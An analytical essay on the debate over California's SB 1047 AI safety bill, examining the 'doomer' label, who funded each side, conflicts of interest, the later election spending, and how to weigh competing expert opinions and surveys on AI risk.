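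The bill nevertheless covered harms far less severe than extinction, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. A legislator who found talk of extinction absurd could still want a company to check whether its model would help someone black out a city. Many supporters argued for the bill on these terms. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and did not mention extinction. In his own article, Lawrence Lessig defended the bill with arguments about liability and circuit breakers.

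Wiener told Lofgren that existential risk was "not the focus" of the bill. This was true of the listed harms, but they overlap with existential risk more than he suggested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes from AI to extinction in the academic literature. One is an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests. The other is accident or misuse, such as a malicious person using AI to design a deadlier pathogen. A rule against helping people make biological weapons therefore guards against a mass-casualty attack and, for those who believe in that risk, human extinction, but it can be worth having for the first reason alone.

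The evidence for those lesser harms was also incomplete in 2024. Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Another expert, who had tested one model intensively, said that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. Wiener added that OpenAI and Anthropic had named these weapons as a potential threat. Forecasts and company warnings are weaker evidence than published test results, but a reader could weigh them without having an opinion about extinction.

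Bengio and his co-authors told investors who called the risks science fiction that if the risks were imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a poor argument, because a developer would have had to pay for audits and lawyers even if no disaster was possible.

Opponents were right that the bill was written for future models. The Assembly committee responded by citing a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that a government that waited for concrete harm would almost certainly regulate too late. But nobody in 2024 could be sure which tests would work on models that did not yet exist. The two sides disagreed about when to legislate, and a person could take either view without thinking that humanity was in danger.

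### When a backer's beliefs matter

A law's merits depend on what it would do, and SB 1047 would have required the same tests and reports whether its authors feared extinction or merely disliked large technology companies. Its sponsors did not share a motive, since Economic Security California Action cared most about market power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that a person did not have to be a doomer to back the bill.

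An expert's beliefs about risk matter more when legislators have to take the expert's word. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth. The rule removes eight percentage points of risk for someone who puts that chance at 80 percent, but only a tenth of a point for someone who puts it at 1 percent. If both think the disaster would be equally bad, the first person should be willing to pay eighty times as much for the rule. So if Jeffries had Hendrycks's estimate right, Hendrycks's opinion that the bill was worth its costs was weak evidence for a sceptical legislator. His estimate mattered less to his account of what the bill required, because anyone could compare that account with the text.

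Beliefs also matter where a law leaves people discretion. The final bill left officials, auditors and courts to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk, and an expert in AI safety would have sat on the Board of Frontier Models. Someone who thought catastrophe likely would probably have pressed for stricter guidance, so it was reasonable to ask who that expert might be.

A person's beliefs can also count against their judgement if they have led to confident predictions that failed. To show this, a critic has to find the predictions and check them. A critic can call someone a "doomer" without doing either. The word is also applied both to people who expect catastrophe and to people who think a 1 percent chance of it justifies some paperwork requirements.

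### The objection from present harms

Some researchers who study the damage AI already does had a different complaint. Alex Hanna was head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit founded by former members of Google's ethical AI team. In KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, she said the bill showed lawmakers paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. She wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. Lofgren's letter made a similar point about misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs.

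Swoboda and colleagues call the general form of this objection the Distraction Argument. Its proponents say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation, and turns politicians' attention towards future technology. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They added that more investment could also support work on current problems. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

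The history of SB 1047 fits the Distraction Argument badly in one respect. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill instead of using the fear of catastrophe to promote it. The bill would have replaced some of their voluntary promises with legal duties.

In reply, Wiener told Fortune that "you can't do everything in one bill". He explained in his letter to Lofgren that the Legislature usually considers proposals one at a time, and he listed nine other AI bills then before it. According to KQED's account of the session, at least five of the nine passed, including measures on election deepfakes, digital replicas of dead people and tools for detecting AI-generated content.

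AB 2930, the most ambitious bill on discrimination, failed. It would have required developers to assess the impact of their systems, with fines of $25,000 for each violation involving discriminatory AI. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. Nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including large technology firms, a health insurer and a dating app. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that had strengthened SB 1047 in June, so SB 1047's supporters were not simply indifferent to discrimination. Industry lobbying seems to explain the failure better than distraction does, although nobody can know how AB 2930 would have fared without SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group that had lobbied for AB 2930, complained of "gaping holes" in the state's AI rules but still called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

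### Whether the label worked, and its later use

There is little sign that the word "doomer" changed any votes in the Legislature. The Assembly committee had written about extinction in its own analysis and still backed the bill. Both houses passed it by wide margins after a summer of attacks using the label.

The label's effect on Governor Newsom is harder to judge. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote of protecting against "actual threats", praised efforts "rooted in science and fact", and pointed to the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". This resembles Ng's contrast between hypothetical and concrete risks. But House Science Committee Democrats had published Lofgren's letter, which drew much the same contrast without the insult, so Newsom's wording cannot show that the label influenced him.

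The "doomer" label may have done more to shape how supporters talked. Wiener and the four professors answered it directly, then discussed harms involving weapons and infrastructure, and Hendrycks presented the bill as a matter of national security. But the bill listed those harms before the August letters, so supporters may simply have been describing its contents.

Critics kept making the argument after the bill failed. The California Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Business Issues*, published in February 2025, described SB 1047 as an attempt to regulate "a technology that does not yet exist" against threats that did not appear imminent. David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, used the word itself in August 2025, when he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were staying close to one another in ability, whereas doomers had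 expected one to improve itself far beyond the rest. Even if Sacks was right about that, it had no bearing on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

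## Questions about who paid for each side

The phrase "Doomer billionaires" was partly an accusation about money. Opponents said rich donors with odd beliefs had paid for SB 1047, and that one of the people behind it stood to profit. Supporters pointed out that the loudest critics were companies and investors protecting their returns. There was some truth in both accusations, and four questions help compare them: whether the person's financial interest was public when they spoke, how large it was, whether it favoured the position they took, and whether they had held that position before the money arrived.

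### The sponsors' donors

Critics focused most on the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill. The center had received several large grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker closely tied to effective altruism. The largest was $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists three more from 2023: $1.43 million in February for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes (*Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*), $4.03 million in April (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*) and $1.87 million in October (*Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). The four grants total about $12.5 million.

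Open Philanthropy called the October payment an "exit grant", a term funders normally use when they are ending their support, and expected it to cover about a year of running costs. Wiener had published his placeholder bill a month before the grant and introduced SB 1047 four months after it, so the money was probably still paying salaries during the fight over the bill. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*, an online database entry flagged as needing attention, lists another $1 million in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

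The grants went to the center. Its advocacy arm, the Action Fund, was a separate organisation whose origins critics found suspicious. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, reported that Wiener had contacted the center about AI regulation, and that the center had then set up the Action Fund, which wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, had described much of this on a podcast in May. He said the fund had given technical advice and Wiener's office had made the final decisions. Bill sponsors in California ordinarily work this way, though readers unfamiliar with Sacramento might not have known that.

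Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to reduce existential risk from AI, and it funded the center because the center shared that aim. This differs from owning shares in a company that a law would help. But some donors also had commercial interests. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Good Ventures, took part in it. It is hard to say whether those investments gave them a reason to support or oppose the bill, because it would have imposed costs on Anthropic as well as its competitors.

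Encode Justice, now called Encode, had a more mixed set of funders. It lists two that fund work on existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channeled Tallinn's reported gift. It also lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, but gives no amounts. InfluenceWatch, a critical watchdog, traces Encode's first funding to Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. Pluribus News reports that Omidyar Network also contributes to the youth fund. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, but accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees.

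The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, focuses on market power, so fear of extinction and the donors who shared it probably don't explain the whole bill.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most damaging accusation against a supporter concerned Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing AI models and making them more secure. On 2 July 2024, he testified for SB 1047 before a judiciary committee of the Legislature. Gray Swan did not launch publicly until 16 July, so legislators were unlikely to know about it unless he told them.

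Critics quickly pointed out that the bill required outside audits. Hendrycks replied on X the next day that an auditor would check whether a developer had kept its promises, as an accounting firm might, and would not judge how good the developer's tests were. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits.

In its article of 19 July, Pirate Wires argued that this missed the point because Gray Swan could have gained from the bill without auditing anyone. Auditors would need test results to examine, and Shade, one of the company's first two products, could help produce them. The article also noted that Hendrycks called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Pirate Wires wrongly reported that the planned regulator could choose the auditors, but later corrected the error.

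On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) stated that it had no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) later reported that Hendrycks had also announced the decision on X. Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million, but this figure is uncertain because it came from an admirer and Gray Swan was a private company that had launched only days earlier.

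The critics had found a real conflict of interest, but profit does not explain well why Hendrycks supported the bill. He had studied AI safety as a graduate student, and his center had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and told TIME that he took $1 a year and no shares to avoid conflicts of interest. The bill would have covered only a few developers, and when he agreed to give up his stake, it would not have required audits until 2028.

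It is fair to criticise his timing. A witness who helps to shape a bill on AI testing should tell legislators about his AI testing company before they learn of it elsewhere. Giving up his shares removed his financial interest in later votes, but he had held the shares while the Legislature was rewriting the bill.

### Investors, companies and their lobbying

Andreessen Horowitz's interest was much easier to see. The firm was a large investor in AI companies, and it openly told Wiener in August that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment". Y Combinator had a similar interest through the startups it funds. Anyone who knew what the two firms did could take their interest into account.

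An investor's financial interest matters more for some claims than for others. Venture capitalists know which companies they would stop funding if a law passed, so their forecasts about investment deserved some attention, even though they had a reason to exaggerate. They had no comparable expertise on perjury or the meaning of "reasonable assurance", and anyone could check their claims on those subjects against the bill's text.

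The large technology companies also had a direct interest, since the bill would have regulated their models. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent legislators long letters about it. Local News Matters (2024) noted that the letters contained little about the whistleblower protections, which would have covered the companies' own staff. The companies focused on harm to open-source software and startups, which was a more appealing argument than complaining about their own costs.

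Trade associations can make this kind of interest harder to see. Chamber of Progress, one of the bill's earliest opponents, receives money from Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Tech Policy Press. A legislator who counted the association and its funders as separate parties would have counted some of the same interests twice.

State filings show how much companies spent on lobbying, but a company's total can be mistaken for spending on SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, when the bill was nearing its final votes, up from an average of about $261,000 per quarter over the previous two quarters. Google gave $9.75 million of the total to two associations that advertised against bills to make technology companies pay for news. The remaining $950,000 or so covered more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of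 the governor's office and state agencies.

Amazon spent $918,000 in the same quarter and Meta nearly $366,000. The news bills threatened both companies too. California does not require companies to report their spending on each bill, according to a second CalMatters (2024) analysis, so nobody can give a reliable total for lobbying against SB 1047. OpenAI reported spending $430,000 that quarter in filings covered by Axios (2024), but that was for federal lobbying.

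Wiener played down Google's lobbying in the Capitol, telling CalMatters that it was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company had opposed his bill mostly online. On 13 September, Google gave a total of $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The Legislature had already passed SB 1047, and Newsom, who still had to decide on it, received none of the money.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

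Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote an essay in Fortune in August 2024 warning that the bill would harm the AI ecosystem. She was also building a startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Supporters of the bill could therefore question her financial interests, as critics had just questioned Hendrycks's.

Li's dealings with Andreessen Horowitz began well before her essay. Martin Casado and Sarah Wang of the firm wrote in *What's In a World?* (2024) that they had known her for nearly two decades, that she had often advised the firm on AI, and that she approached it about World Labs in 2023. The press first reported World Labs' existence in May 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For 'Spatial' AI Start-Up*. A news report that TechYes reproduces, apparently from July, already named Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures as backers.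 Li had joined Radical Ventures, an investment fund, as a partner the year before.

Fei-Fei Li's startup, World Labs, announced on 13 September, two weeks before the veto, that it had raised $230 million (Reuters, *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup*, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz was among the lead investors. A later Fortune profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, mentioned both the funding and her essay.

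If the July report is genuine, an attentive reader could have known about the investment when the essay came out. But most readers do not look up a famous professor's investors, so a disclosure should have appeared beside the essay. The $230 million belonged to the company, so it is a poor measure of how much Li personally stood to gain or lose. The bill would have covered World Labs only if one of its models passed the thresholds for both computing and cost. The investment gave Li a reason to share Andreessen Horowitz's view of regulation, but there is no evidence that it changed her mind.

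### What a conflict of interest shows

The four questions give different answers for the main participants:

| Person or group | Public at the time? | Size | Favoured their position? | View came before the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (grants) | Yes, in grant records | About $12.5 million in 2022–23 | Yes, through shared aims | Probably |
| Hendrycks (Gray Swan) | Only after he testified | Perhaps $20 million | Yes, but weakly | Yes |
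| Andreessen Horowitz (AI investments) | Yes | Nearly 100 companies | Yes | Unclear |
| Google and Meta (their own models) | Yes | Costs of compliance and possible penalties | Yes | Unclear |
| Li (World Labs) | Apparently, in press reports | Company raised $230 million | Yes, but indirectly | Unclear |

In every case, the financial interest favoured the position the person or group took. This does not necessarily mean that money shaped their opinions. The opinions may have come first, since donors choose organisations they already agree with, and people who are enthusiastic about a technology start companies and invest in them. It therefore matters what each person or group believed before the money was involved. This is hard to establish for Li, because she approached Andreessen Horowitz before SB 1047 existed.

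A conflict of interest gives someone a reason, apart from the evidence, to reach a particular conclusion. It does not show that they are dishonest or wrong. Its effect can be shown with Goldman's probability argument. If an expert would endorse a claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, an endorsement should multiply a listener's odds on the claim by four. If a financial interest leads the expert to endorse the claim in half of the cases where they otherwise would not, those figures rise to 90 and 60 percent, and an endorsement should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

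If an expert's interest were strong enough to produce an endorsement every time, the endorsement would not be evidence for or against the claim. Critics of Hendrycks therefore had a reason to give his support less weight, but not to conclude that the bill was bad. Likewise, Li's backing from investors was no reason to think the bill was good. The Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" objection had held up despite its members' interests, because the committee could check it against the bill's text.

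An endorsement that goes against the endorser's own interest deserves extra weight. AI company employees who donate to Encode may be an example, if Encode is right that they want their own industry regulated. But some of them may expect regulation to hurt competitors more than their own company.

Funding also affects how many people a legislator hears from, so the number of letters and witnesses on each side partly reflects its budget. The Center for AI Safety would probably have held the same views without $12.5 million in funding, but it would have had fewer staff to argue for them. A venture capital firm can likewise pay lawyers to write a 14-page letter, while most startup founders cannot.

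### Legal demands and election money

After the veto, both sides kept asking who was paying the other. In October 2025 Encode, by then a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidating it with legal demands, according to a fundsforNGOs summary of a Fortune report. OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered by pointing to Encode's support for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company, according to a second fundsforNGOs summary.

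OpenAI could reasonably want to know whether a business rival was paying its critics. But supporting Musk's side in a lawsuit is not evidence of taking his money, and Encode's rule against gifts from executives at frontier AI companies would rule out donations from Musk, who heads xAI. Legal demands are also expensive for a very small organisation to answer, whatever OpenAI's reason for making them.

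The sums grew much larger in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its main opponent, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a committee that favoured safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

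Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups, counting both sides. The fight could be described in 2024 as philanthropists against industry, but by 2026 part of the industry was funding each side. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rules it was asking for.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. An Intercept analysis of federal filings put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on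 AI safety, so it is hard to say that either network got the result it paid for. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Public First Action, part of the rival network, is a nonprofit, and nonprofits can often keep their donors' names private. Voters in 2026 therefore had more trouble tracing some of this money than legislators had in 2024 tracing a published grant or a venture capital firm's investments.

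Wiener ran in the same elections for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. In April Saikat Chakrabarti, one of his rivals, said that AI companies were backing Wiener as a "reward" for helping them to weaken regulation, New India Abroad reported. Critics in 2024 had made nearly the opposite accusation, that wealthy believers in AI doom had paid for rules that were too strict. Chakrabarti was right that SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047. But Wiener had first taken SB 1047 through the Legislature, and Newsom's veto of it explains the weaker law better than a payment two years later does.

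Public First Action put "another $3 million" behind Wiener in October, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026), which took the figure from Punchbowl News. After the election, MIT Technology Review reported that his campaign had received more than $3 million from the group, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). "Received" is probably the wrong word, because federal law does not let such a group give a candidate millions of dollars, although it may independently spend unlimited amounts to support one.

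Wiener's own campaign had raised $5.7 million, according to federal records cited in The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network’s Choice*, an article by local critics. That was about $3 million more than his final opponent, Connie Chan, had raised. Gilman and Zhou (2026) also reported this lead in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*. The outside group's money was therefore large even for this race. Wiener won in November, although Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

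Wiener rejected the criticism of Public First Action's support, saying the group backed his campaign because no other American lawmaker had introduced and passed AI regulation before him. He exaggerated, since California alone had passed several other AI laws in 2024, but his main point was sound. He introduced SB 1047 more than two years before the spending that Chakrabarti complained about, so the money cannot explain why he wrote it. His record is less useful for judging what he will do next. In Congress he wants compulsory audits and a kill switch requirement, and he may have to vote on how strictly they apply to Anthropic.

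## Prominent AI scientists for and against the bill

Knowing who was paying whom could help legislators decide whose claims to discount, but they still had to judge whether the danger was real and whether SB 1047 was a good way to deal with it. Both sides had the support of famous scientists. In mid-July 2024, Fortune listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters, and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among its critics. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time. In August, some of these scientists began responding to each other publicly.

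### Li's essay and the professors' letter

The exchange began on 6 August, when Li (2024) warned in an essay for Fortune that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and small companies most. She argued that developers would be liable when someone misused their models, even though nobody can predict every use. She thought the bill's "kill switch" requirement would make programmers wary of building on a model that someone else might delete, and that universities would suffer because their students learn from open-weight models. She also complained that the bill used an arbitrary threshold to decide which models to regulate and did not address bias or deepfakes.

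Li's points about liability and the kill switch were legal claims, and they were partly wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is often sceptical of the AI industry's claims, answered her point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He explained that developers had to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of catastrophes, which is much less than predicting every use. Li's fear that models could be deleted depended on the shutdown duty covering downloaded copies, which was possible but unlikely under the July wording. She also wrote that the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, but a newly trained model had to meet both conditions.

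Li's argument about universities was stronger. They cannot afford to train the largest models, so their researchers depend on what companies choose to release. If companies had stopped releasing weights, academic work would have suffered, and Li was well placed to say how much. But she had no special knowledge of whether companies would have stopped, which depended on their lawyers and business plans. She added that academic models might come under the bill if public investment grew, but a university would first have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for one new model, or do a very large amount of fine-tuning on a model that the bill already covered. Her essay called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster.

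The next day Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In its article on the letter, TIME noted that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote what is widely considered the standard AI textbook, and that Li's startup had money from Andreessen Horowitz.

Bengio and colleagues argued that California should pass the bill, which they called "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They wrote that companies were building models able to act without human direction, that such models could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that some of these dangers might arrive "within years, rather than decades". They added that companies had strong financial reasons to cut corners and that Congress was gridlocked. The bill, they noted, required no licence and did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable for a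 catastrophe even if they had taken every proper precaution.

In a letter supporting the bill, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig described themselves as "some of the experts who understand these systems most". This was fair for the three computer scientists but not for Lessig, a law professor. They cited no test results or other evidence for their claims about AI, so legislators had to take those claims on trust.

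Lessig's involvement should have made the legal claims more reliable, and most of them were accurate. But the four professors repeated two of Wiener's July claims that the bill's text did not support: that it applied to every developer doing business in California, and that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Bengio repeated the cost claim a week later. If they all relied on the same summary of the bill, their agreement was not evidence that the summary was right.

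The four professors called it "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests. Their claim is plausible, but none of them is an economist, and it doesn't address the worry that founders might start companies elsewhere or that investors might back fewer startups.

### Bengio's reply to Li

Bengio replied to Li on 15 August, the day the last Assembly committee amended the bill. Fortune published the reply with a note that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it. Bengio praised Li's scientific work and agreed with her that federal rules would be better and that AI needed a "moonshot mentality" (Bengio 2024, *Yoshua Bengio*). He disagreed about the bill's burden, because large companies had already promised, at the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul, to do much of what it required. He argued that turning these promises into law would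 stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over careful ones.

He also answered her criticism of the kill switch, pointing out that a developer's duty to be able to shut down a model ended when the model left its control. He was more candid about open models than many supporters of the bill. He wrote that he had always favoured open source but did not consider it good in all circumstances, and that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". His example was an open model that nobody could now withdraw, even though people were using it to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The example shows why releasing weights is irreversible, but it has little bearing on SB 1047, which would not have treated that crime as a critical harm.

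Bengio's arguments for the bill were in tension. He wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework", and the August letter had blamed self-regulation for the disasters at Boeing. Yet he and his co-signers also recommended the bill as a light measure because it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. These positions are consistent only if somebody checks the assessments. Bengio could point to the bill's provisions for outside auditors and lawsuits by the Attorney General, but those provisions also made the bill less light.

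Goldman suggests that laypeople watch how well each expert responds to the other's points. Bengio responded to more of Li's points than Li had to those of the bill's supporters. Li's essay never discussed biological weapons or cyberattacks, so readers could not tell whether she thought those dangers were unreal or only thought the bill was a poor way to address them. But Li wrote before Bengio did, and he did not answer her best argument, which was about university research.

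### Ng's case for regulating applications

Andrew Ng objected to the bill on principle, because he wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. A general-purpose model can help a student, a chemist or a swindler, so how much harm it does depends on how people use it. Ng proposed measures such as rules against deepfake pornography, watermarks on AI-generated material, and investment in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Surya Ganguli of Stanford expressed the same view when he signed the veto letter by Stoica and colleagues, leaving the comment "Regulate use cases".

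An advantage of regulating applications is that a regulator examining a medical chatbot knows roughly who will use it and what could go wrong, whereas the developer of a general model has to consider misuse in every field. The approach works best when the person deploying the application is identifiable and wants to obey the law. Someone planning a biological attack is already breaking the law and will not seek approval. The model's developer may be the only law-abiding party able to find out in advance whether the model would help. Ng's proposal therefore suits bias, fraud and medical error better than the critical harms in SB 1047.

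Ng's side could reply that developers cannot reliably find this out. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses made that argument in a statement against the bill. Junior researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed the statement. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, quoted the signatories' objection to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". The signatories also feared that companies would release fewer open models. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology opposed the bill in a separate open letter.

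The complaint about testing was probably the most important scientific disagreement in the debate. If nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous, a duty to test it produces paperwork and false confidence. But in September, employees of AI companies called such tests "feasible and appropriate" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Weak tests also gave supporters an argument, because a company could not use them to show that its model was safe. Supporters could add that making companies test models and record the results was a way to improve the tests. Opponents could answer that a court should not judge anyone by methods that were still immature.

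The main claims mixed AI science with law and economics:

| Claim | Who made it | Subject | Within their field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks could arise within years | The four professors | AI science | Yes, except for Lessig |
| Tests of a model's capabilities are unscientific | University of California researchers | AI science | Yes |
| The bill requires no licence and imposes no strict liability | The four professors | Law | Only for Lessig |
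| Developers will be liable for misuse they cannot predict | Li | Law | No |
| The bill will not drive startups out of California | The four professors | Economics | No |
| Companies will stop releasing open models | LeCun | Economics and law | Partly, since his employer released them |
| Academic research will suffer | Li | University research | Yes, but it depends on what companies do |

### Turing Award winners on both sides

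Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, supported the bill and the third opposed it, but a legislator could not infer much from that majority. If a Turing Award winner judges a bill correctly six times in ten, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the bill is good by 1.5, and each objection divides them by 1.5. The objection cancels one of the endorsements, so a legislator who initially gave the bill a 50 percent chance of being good would raise that to 60 percent. Even 60 percent is too high, because Hinton and Bengio wrote their letter together and their judgments were not independent.

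The split was more informative about the danger itself. It showed that serious scientists stood on both sides, and that some people within the field feared a catastrophe. A legislator who could not tell which laureate was right had no reason to assume it was the least worried one. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). LeCun considers the chance of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The two figures may not describe quite the same event, but weighting them equally gives a 10 percent chance, which is very high for a disaster.

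Averaging is unreliable because whoever chooses the experts can change the result. *Why do Experts Disagree* also quotes Roman Yampolskiy, another AI researcher, who estimates 99 percent. Including him raises the average to about 40 percent.

### Why signatures are weak evidence

Counting more names does not solve this problem if the signers are self-selected. People signed the veto letter through an open web form, and its list of 228 names includes four people twice. Nine signers gave a professorship as their job, while many more were founders, executives or investors. LeCun is listed as a professor at New York University, with no mention of Meta.

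Many signers clearly had not reached their views independently. The list includes six people from the company Kindo, three of whom signed twice, and seven from Black Forest Labs, which develops image-generating models. Five were from the Abundance Institute, a think tank. One signer, an associate at a consultancy, said that lawmakers should "respect the opposition of brilliant AI thinkers like Joscha Bach". Bach had also signed, so by Goldman's reasoning the associate's signature adds no further evidence.

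In their comments, signers also gave different reasons for opposing the bill. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, feared it would end the open models that research depends on, including safety research. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought the reasonable care standard would lead every company to copy the others' safety practices, discouraging better ones. Another signer called AI "overblown marketing", and several believed large companies wanted the bill in order to crush their competitors. Someone could reject most of these arguments and still sign, so the number of signatures does not measure how many people accepted any one of them.

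Supporters' lists had similar weaknesses. The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers on their side, but some of the best-known supporters appear on more than one list, so adding the lists together would count them more than once. Hinton signed both the August letter and the AI company employees' statement. Lessig signed the August letter and a later one from academics, who called the bill a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk.

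An experiment at Harvard suggests how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of AI risk put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50 percent before it began. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The wording and answer format differed somewhat, and AI had advanced in between, so self-selection does not explain the whole gap. But people who choose to attend an event about a danger are a poor guide to what a profession thinks.

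### What surveys of AI researchers found

The 2023 figure comes from the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The team's invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and people were paid to take part. Of those invited, 2,778, or 15 percent, answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the results in January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

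Grace and her co-authors randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent for most versions and 10 percent for one. One version with a median of 5 percent drew 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. On a separate question, 38 percent of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement*, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, cites this figure in support of a "broad consensus" about the threat, though the other 62 percent put the chance below one in ten.

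Newspapers reported the result as a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, although the question also covered disempowerment. Critics thought the number was misleading, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Worried researchers might also have been more likely to respond. Grace defended her own survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by looking only at researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was also 5 percent, so people with a special interest in AI safety could not have produced the result.

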